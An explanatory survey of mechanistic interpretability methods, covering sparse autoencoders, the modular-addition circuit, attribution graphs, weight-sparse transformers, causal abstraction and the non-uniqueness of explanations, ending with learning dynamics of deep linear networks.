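The readings are perfect when one feature is present and wrong when two are. This trade-off improves quickly with more entries, because a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

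Asking what the second entry means is a mistake, because the entry is part of both B and C. This overlap isn't a fault in the network. In superposition, features are directions, and each neuron is just one of the axes people use to describe them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Finding the directions is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many there are or what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. It takes an activation vector x from the first network, turns it into a long list f in which most entries are 0, and rebuilds x from that list:

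f = ReLU(We·x + be)

x̂ = Wd·f + bd

Each column of the table Wd is a direction, and the columns together make up a dictionary. The entries of f state how much of each direction is present. In the standard version, training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by the constant λ.

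The penalty determines which of two equally accurate dictionaries has the lower loss. In the example above, a dictionary of A, B and C rebuilds any single feature exactly, with a total activation of 1. A dictionary that holds each axis and its opposite also rebuilds everything exactly, but for B it needs 0.5 of one entry and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37. The loss is therefore lower for A, B and C. The penalty also makes every feature come out slightly too weak. If A is present with strength 1, the loss is smallest when the autoencoder gives it an activation of 1 − λ/2.

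In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They obtained thousands of features, many of them easier to name than the neurons, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept about 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. A year later Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

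The remainder matters more than one would expect from that percentage. When OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists further problems, including dead features, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change with the random starting point. Simpler methods have also matched or beaten sparse autoencoders on some practical tasks.

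### Adding numbers on a circle

A dictionary of features doesn't explain how a network computes one feature from others. One of the most complete accounts of a computation is of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo P, meaning that it divides the sum by P and keeps the remainder. If P is 5, adding 2 and 4 gives 6, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on parts of such tables and in 2022 reported delayed generalisation, which they named grokking. In one run the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to predict the rest of the table correctly.

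In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. It had one layer, and they had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for P = 113. The network places each number n on a circle, at an angle of 2πkn/P for some whole number k, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Write A for the angle of a, and B for the angle of b. The network then uses the identities

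cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

to find the point at which the two angles add up. It has no component that multiplies, but its attention and ReLU neurons approximate the products. Finally, it gives each possible answer c, whose angle is C, the score

cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

The score is highest when c is the right answer. Take P = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4. Steps on this circle are 72 degrees wide, so 2 lies at 144 degrees and 4 at 288. The identities give

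cos(A + B) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31

sin(A + B) = (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95

which is the point at 72 degrees, where the number 1 lies. The angles add up to 432 degrees, one full turn too many, but a full turn leads back to the same point. The circle therefore takes care of the remainder without any division.

| Answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.31 |
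| 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.81 |

With P = 113 and k = 1, this method would be fragile, because the answers next to the right one would score 0.998. The real network adds the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this formula by changing the network, since it is easy to find formulas that merely resemble a network's behaviour. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single k. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by about 3%. Removing any one of the five values of k from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by about 70%, so the parts that the explanation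 leaves out were mostly noise. The output layer uses ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each k. Deleting these directions raised the loss to about 5.3, which is worse than the 4.7 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

The account also explains the delay. The network first memorised its examples, then built up the circular method over thousands of steps. Accuracy on new pairs stayed poor during those steps because the memorised answers still interfered. Training also penalised large weights, and the circular method needs less weight than a long list of answers, so the network eventually dropped the list and accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues could measure the gradual change inside the network before the sudden improvement in its test results.

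The cosine formula doesn't account for about 5% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the simple description. This is very little for an explanation of a trained network to leave out. But the task makes this network unusually easy to explain, because people already knew the mathematics of adding on a circle and the network does nothing else.

### Attribution graphs

Some parts of a large transformer are nearly as easy to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how a model completes a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. One attention head marks each word with the word before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word marked "Aunt", which is "Sally", and copies it. The feedforward layers are harder to interpret because superposition is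 worst there.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced these layers with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features take over the layer's calculation. In Anthropic's version, each feature can contribute to every later feedforward layer. They trained one with 30 million features for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

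An attribution graph then shows how the active features produced a single answer. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that leads to the later one. These products add up correctly only because the researchers fix each attention head's pattern and the scaling that keeps activations in range for that prompt. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent what the features failed to capture.

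For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One uses features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to estimate the answer at roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digits and contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature supports answers ending in 5. Such answers are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

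A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers tested several of these graphs by intervening on the model. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's output was "Sacramento".

This method explains much less of the model than the analysis of the small adding network did. Running on transcoder features alone, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens,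 since the graph takes the attention patterns as given, and that the weights between features are noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for every prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 is good evidence about how Haiku computes that sum, but weaker evidence about how it adds in general.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the replacement by training a network that is easier to read. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

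The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it well with every other part held at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Each circuit was also necessary for its task, because the model did badly when the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

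The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark closes the string. Researchers had already found neurons that track quotation marks in recurrent networks in 2015, as Barez and colleagues recount. Gao and colleagues add the complete path from the opening mark to the closing one.

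Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one in 20. The researchers therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model output only one closing bracket, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model output two when it needed one. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, although the researchers had found the problem by studying a sparse model.

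Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger networks have smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three circuits closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They could only partly untangle the third, which tracks the type of a variable. Even in the quotation circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

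Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect.

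So few weights remain that each one may have a meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this systematically. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should restore nearly all of the lost performance, while keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should restore almost none. A rule that covers more than half the text doesn't count.

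| Model | Weights that pass on the same text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from the middle column to the last shows why explanations need to be tested on fresh inputs. In Pythia, about one weight in eight seems to have a meaning, but nearly all of these meanings fail to hold on new text. Sparse training helps, especially with the weights that matter most, and roughly a quarter of those pass the stricter test. But most of the surviving weights still have no short description. A rule of this kind also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

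### Taking apart the weights

In a dense model, single weights are a poor unit for the same reason that single neurons are. Parameter decomposition looks for better units among combinations of weights. Sparse autoencoders divide up activations, which are the results of a calculation, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights that carry it out. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published one method, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025. It writes a table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces,

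W = u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + … + um·vmᵀ,

where each piece reads one weighted sum of the inputs (given by v) and sends the result along one direction (given by u). A small extra network estimates how important each piece is for a given input. Training asks for three things: the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be important for any one input, and the network's output must survive when the unimportant pieces are randomly weakened or removed.

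The adding network for exclusive-or shows how describing a network by parts other than its neurons can avoid repetition. All four weights into its hidden layer are 1, and together they form a single part that adds x1 and x2 and sends the sum to both hidden neurons. Describing the network neuron by neuron means stating the sum twice, although the network needs it only once.

The same network also shows why the method weakens pieces by random amounts as well as removing them. For the input (1, 1), the correct output is 0. If we delete the piece, the sum falls from 2 to 0 and the output is still 0, so the piece looks unimportant. If we only halve it, the sum falls to 1 and the output changes to 1, which shows that the network was using the piece.

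Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method on toy networks whose correct parts they already knew, and it recovered those parts. This is strong evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't explain any of a large language model's behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also question whether the pieces reflect the model's computation or the pressures of training the decomposition. They avoid the problem by studying sparse models, whose weights don't need decomposing.

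### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for one particular kind of feature in full-sized models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are directions that make the model more disposed to say a certain word, either now or later. To find them, they measure how a small change to the residual stream h at one layer and position t alters the final layer, at that position and every later one t′. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

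J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t)

The Jacobian lens, a tool named by Gurnee and colleagues, applies J to an activation and then runs the model's usual last step on the result, which gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The averaging in J picks out directions that lead to a word in general and filters out those that do so in only one context.

The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers show "spider". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they show 21, then 42, and finally 49. To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

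On 50 questions of this type, which require an unspoken intermediate step, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, so the model seems to identify the animal first. This makes it less likely that the experiment only swapped the answers, which could happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some "8".

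These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether that small part plays a special role, Gurnee and colleagues used another method to obtain directions for the intermediate concepts, then split each direction into the portion the lens can detect and the rest. Swapping the detectable portion changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which carried most of the variance, changed it on 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the detectable portion in later layers.

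The comparison with a global workspace comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a few items at a time to many specialised processes. In separate prompts, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may use the wrong directions for them.

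Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, which covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or extracting answers from a text. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps held information that the activations would otherwise have to hold.

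The lens identifies an intermediate result and shows that later layers use it, but not how the weights get from "spider" to 8. It can only identify concepts that fit into a single token. Models also do much of their processing without using these directions. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens as it did so, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

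## Whether an explanation from the parts is unique and faithful

Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's answer about legs by swapping its internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", but a different account of the model might predict the same result. Several recent papers argue that this is normal, and that many mechanistic explanations of one behaviour pass the usual tests, including some that contradict each other.

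Uniqueness and faithfulness can fail separately. An explanation isn't unique if another explanation passes the same tests. To be faithful, it must match what the network computes, including on inputs that nobody used to find it. An explanation may be unfaithful even if the researcher has thought of no other.

### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers often accept a circuit if it gives the same outputs as the whole network once they remove everything else. More than one circuit can pass this test. In the three-neuron network for exclusive-or, the second neuron responds only when the inputs add up to less than 0, so it does nothing on the four rows of the table. The circuit with this neuron and the circuit without it therefore both match the whole network's outputs exactly.

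It can also be unclear what a neuron in a circuit does. In the adding network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows. The neuron computes "or" if we count values above 0.5 as "true", but "and" if we count only values above 1.5. We can rule out the second reading here because the other hidden neuron already computes "and". Both neurons would then be "false" for (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the output neuron could not give different outputs for these rows. In a larger network, more readings remain possible.

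Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on exclusive-or. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 perfect ones. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label a circuit's neurons with logic gates, which makes over 45,000 explanations. They also started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

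When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. They couldn't try every circuit in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

I think the problem is less serious than these numbers suggest. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so many of the 85 are presumably variants of each other. A truth table with four rows also rules out very few circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, so fewer explanations may fit it. Méloux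 and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to go away in large models needs to show why it would. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Causal abstraction

A stricter test compares the steps inside the network with the steps of the proposed algorithm. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The test requires a map of which activations correspond to which step.

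In practice, researchers run the network on one input but replace some activations with the values they would have on another input. They do the same to the algorithm and measure the proportion of cases in which the two outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A possible explanation is that the adding network computes "or" and "and", and outputs 1 when "or" is true and "and" is false. We map h1 to "or" and h2 to "and", and count any value above 0.5 as true.

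| Input | Replacement | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | h2 from (1, 1) | −1 (false) | false |
| (1, 1) | h2 from (0, 1) | 2 (true) | true |
| (0, 0) | h1 from (1, 1) | 2 (true) | true |
| (1, 1) | h1 from (0, 0) | −2 (false) | false |

The network and the algorithm also agree under every other replacement, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. So far we have described the same network as adding its inputs and subtracting twice the excess. The logical description is compatible with that one but coarser, because it ignores whether h1 is 1 or 2.

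A different algorithm for exclusive-or first checks for "x1 but not x2" and then for "x2 but not x1". It gets every answer right but fails the test. The hidden activations are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map from them can recover which input was 1.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

The adding network fails to match this algorithm because it discards information. If every layer keeps all the information about the input, almost any algorithm will match the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for maps from network to algorithm that can be arbitrarily complex. Such a map can use any reversible change of coordinates on a layer's activations, and then assign the algorithm's steps to the new coordinates.

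For example, suppose that a hidden layer only copies x1 and x2, and that later layers compute exclusive-or. A flexible map can compute whether both inputs are 1 and store the result in a coordinate labelled "and". We then run the network on (0, 1) and replace that coordinate with its value from (1, 1). No real input produces the resulting combination, so the map can be chosen to translate it back into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The test therefore succeeds even if the network never computes "and".

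The proof also assumes that the network solves the task and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that can produce it. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for large models, though they acknowledge exceptions. They found that the matching works in practice, even for networks that can't do the task.

They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence introduced two people and described one giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two is the giver and outputs the other name. With a flexible map, models of every size matched this algorithm perfectly when their weights were still random. The largest model started to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but it matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout.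 Networks with random weights don't solve the task, so their match with the algorithm cannot show how they solve it.

### What restricting the map assumes

Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear maps. In these experiments, a linear map can only rotate or reflect the activations, so each step of the algorithm has to correspond to a fixed set of directions. Because the map can no longer compute the answer separately for each input, agreement between the network and the algorithm is informative again. With a linear map, the largest Pythia model matched the algorithm almost perfectly only once it was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

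The choice of map also affects where a computation seems to happen. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, they could locate the separate comparisons in the early layers, but much less accurately in the third. With flexible maps, they located them almost perfectly in every layer.

The usual justification for using linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions. This is plausible because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, which can read off a direction immediately. But networks also apply nonlinear functions, so they may not store all their information this way, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions. They lean towards the linear results but admit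 that they can't justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task. Using these tests to prove the hypothesis would also be circular, since the linear version assumes it.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Even if features are directions, we still have to find out which ones. Researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that none of the features breaks down into smaller ones.

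One study compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. To compare two autoencoders, it added a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If the reconstruction of the activations improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature mostly repeated what was already there. Both cases were common, and the first shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it.

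In large dictionaries, the training penalty can favour the wrong units. Suppose that every image contains one of three colours and one of three shapes, and that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, can describe it with a single activation of 1.41, using a "blue square" feature that points halfway between the two directions. Both describe the image exactly, but the penalty favours the nine combinations over the six separate colours and shapes because the total activation is lower.

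Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

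These parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something they don't capture. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Still, it gives no reason to expect larger dictionaries to converge on the true features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task.

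### Readable features in a random network

People often judge a dictionary by whether its features can be described. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description, and a test then checks whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to untrained networks.

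Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They randomised everything in some versions but kept the trained vectors that represent each token in others. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Features from the control scored close to chance, as expected. In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

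The likely reason is that text has a structure that random weights don't destroy. A word that always enters the network as the same vector can still be recognised in later layers, and "active on this word" is an easy description to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how many tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that these features represented something more abstract.

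The trained autoencoders may therefore have found real features, as Heap and colleagues point out, but good descriptions alone don't show that they did. In smaller models, the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. The finding also does little to weaken the evidence from experiments such as replacing Texas with California to change a model's answer to Sacramento, because a network with random weights can't name state capitals and the same experiment would fail on it.

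### Rivals that part ways on new inputs

Many explanations that agree on familiar inputs disagree elsewhere. The two circuits for the three-neuron network, for example, seemed equally good only because nobody had tried a negative input. On the input (−1, 0), the circuit with the second neuron outputs 0, as the whole network does, but the circuit without it outputs −2.

Dan Friedman and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens in transformers. They trained models on a code completion task and on strings of nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations. One method kept only the few directions in which the activations varied most. Another grouped similar activations and treated all those in a group as identical. The simplified models behaved very much like the originals on text like the training data, but often didn't on deeper nesting or unfamiliar structures. Sometimes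 the original handled the new strings and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. In both cases, someone who had studied only the simplified version would have wrongly predicted how the original would behave.

Later studies found the same weakness in other methods. Most of the meanings that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights failed on new text. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it matched poorly on sentences with another set. They had otherwise found that these maps worked on new sentences, but a map that has seen all the names may have memorised them, so the test result depends heavily on what counts as a new input.

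Testing on new inputs should therefore eliminate many rival explanations. Some explanations pass such tests, such as Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse model closes brackets. But no finite set of inputs can rule out every alternative. New inputs also can't distinguish two accounts that give the same outputs everywhere but differ in the steps in between, so we need interventions as well.

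### A microprocessor with known parts

Nobody fully understands how a large network works, so it is hard to check the methods for finding mechanisms. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system they did fully understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and in Atari's game console. They recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour to explain.

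First they removed the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest affected only one or two games. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happens to need during its start-up and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

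They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the pixel on the screen, and found some, but this revealed little about what those transistors do. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those neuroscientists measure in brains. A method that summarises the activity in a few patterns picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of these analyses showed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is how an engineer would explain it.

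Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and could repeat any experiment, so more data of the same kind would not have helped much. Interpretability researchers have the same advantages with neural networks and could make the same mistakes. Showing that a model fails without a certain neuron doesn't establish what the neuron does, just as finding a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed didn't establish what the transistor did. The experiment with "spider" and "ant" is better evidence, because the researchers predicted which new answer the model would give. Changing the numbers in the chip's adding circuit and correctly predicting the new sum would likewise have shown something about what that circuit does.

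### Does there have to be one right answer?

Williams and colleagues think part of the problem comes from expecting a network to have one true set of parts. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in explaining a reflex, or it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither account is the only real mechanism. On this view, it isn't a failure if one dictionary contains "Einstein" and another contains "scientist" and "German", and the better one is whichever helps more with the question at hand.

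I think this answers Leask and colleagues well, but not Méloux and colleagues. "Einstein" and "scientist" can both be right because they describe the activations at different levels of detail. But if one explanation labels a neuron "or" and another labels it "and" as a step in the same calculation, they conflict. Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for such conflicts. They grant that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need to resolve them. The rival circuits for the three-neuron network disagree in some experiments, so they are unlike the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. Physicists use both versions, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

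Williams and colleagues also object to treating behaviour as the opposite of mechanism. Unusual mistakes, edge cases and patterns of failure can show which algorithm a network uses, as the input (0.5, 0.5) did for the adding and comparing networks.

In two papers from 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between explanations. By their definition, a mechanistic explanation must describe causes inside the particular model and make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. To compare such explanations, they draw on traditions in the philosophy of science that value accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different facts, among other things. One of these traditions comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. If we can change an explanation's details and it still fits the evidence, those details don't explain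 anything. By this standard, an unrestricted map is a poor basis for an explanation, because we could replace the algorithm with almost any other and still get a match.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, in which researchers use their understanding of a network to prove a guarantee about its performance. Checking every input would also produce a proof, but a very long one. If knowledge of the mechanism allows a much shorter proof with a similarly strong guarantee, that knowledge must capture something true about the network. People using their criteria could still disagree, because one explanation may be simpler and another more accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as future work.

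In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine what each experiment entitles a researcher to conclude, and distinguish several claims that people tend to confuse. Information may be present in a layer without the network using it. Removing information that the network does use will change the output, but that change doesn't show what a component does with the information. A correct description of each component doesn't explain how the components work together. The result at every stage also depends on how the researchers measured it and on whether they studied neurons, features or something larger.

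The effect of disabling a component can overstate or understate what the component contributes. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates this region's contribution. In language models, the effect can instead be too small, because later components sometimes compensate when researchers disable an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

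Hu and colleagues base their proposal on examples from earlier studies, and nobody has yet shown that following it would reduce many rival explanations to one. But it is a reason to look for what stays the same when the details change. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The individual features varied between autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Two autoencoders might therefore divide the same part of the activations into different features.

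## Theories of training that ignore individual neurons

If two dictionaries can divide the same activations into different features, it makes sense to look for quantities that don't depend on the division. Physicists did this for gases with the law PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. They can derive the law by assuming infinitely many particles, yet it describes real containers of gas well, which hold finitely many.

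Simon and colleagues want a theory of this kind for neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It should predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, from the architecture, the data and the training rule. They care more about accurate predictions for the typical case than about guarantees for the worst case. The full theory doesn't exist yet, so the argument for it rests on separate results, some of them decades old. These come from exact solutions of simplified networks, limits of infinite size, and regularities that researchers found by measurement.

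### Networks without the nonlinear function

A deep linear network is a neural network whose layers have no nonlinear function. It can compute no more than a single linear layer can, but theorists study it because, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, hidden layers still greatly change how the network learns.

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. If the weights are v and w, the output is v·w·x. Suppose the right answer is always s·x, and write a for the product v·w, so that training has to bring a up to s. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, gradient descent gives

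τ·dv/dt = w(s − a)

τ·dw/dt = v(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small. The squares v² and w² grow at the same rate, and weights that start out equal therefore stay equal. By the product rule,

τ·da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that the same equation describes much larger linear networks. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the task, training splits into independent copies of the equation, one for each component of the task. A component is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and s measures how strongly the data link the two. In a table of living things and their properties, the division between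 plants and animals would be a stronger component than the difference between a robin and a canary, because it affects more properties.

Starting from a0, the time a component takes to reach the level a is

t = (τ/2s)·ln[a(s − a0) / (a0(s − a))].

With a0 = 0.01, a component of strength 4 reaches 90% of its final value after about 1.0τ, and a component of strength 1 after about 3.4τ. A network without the hidden layer follows τ·da/dt = s − a instead, so both components reach 90% at about the same time.

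| Strength of the component | Time to 90% with a hidden layer | Time to 90% without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0τ | 2.3τ |
| 1 | 3.4τ | 2.3τ |

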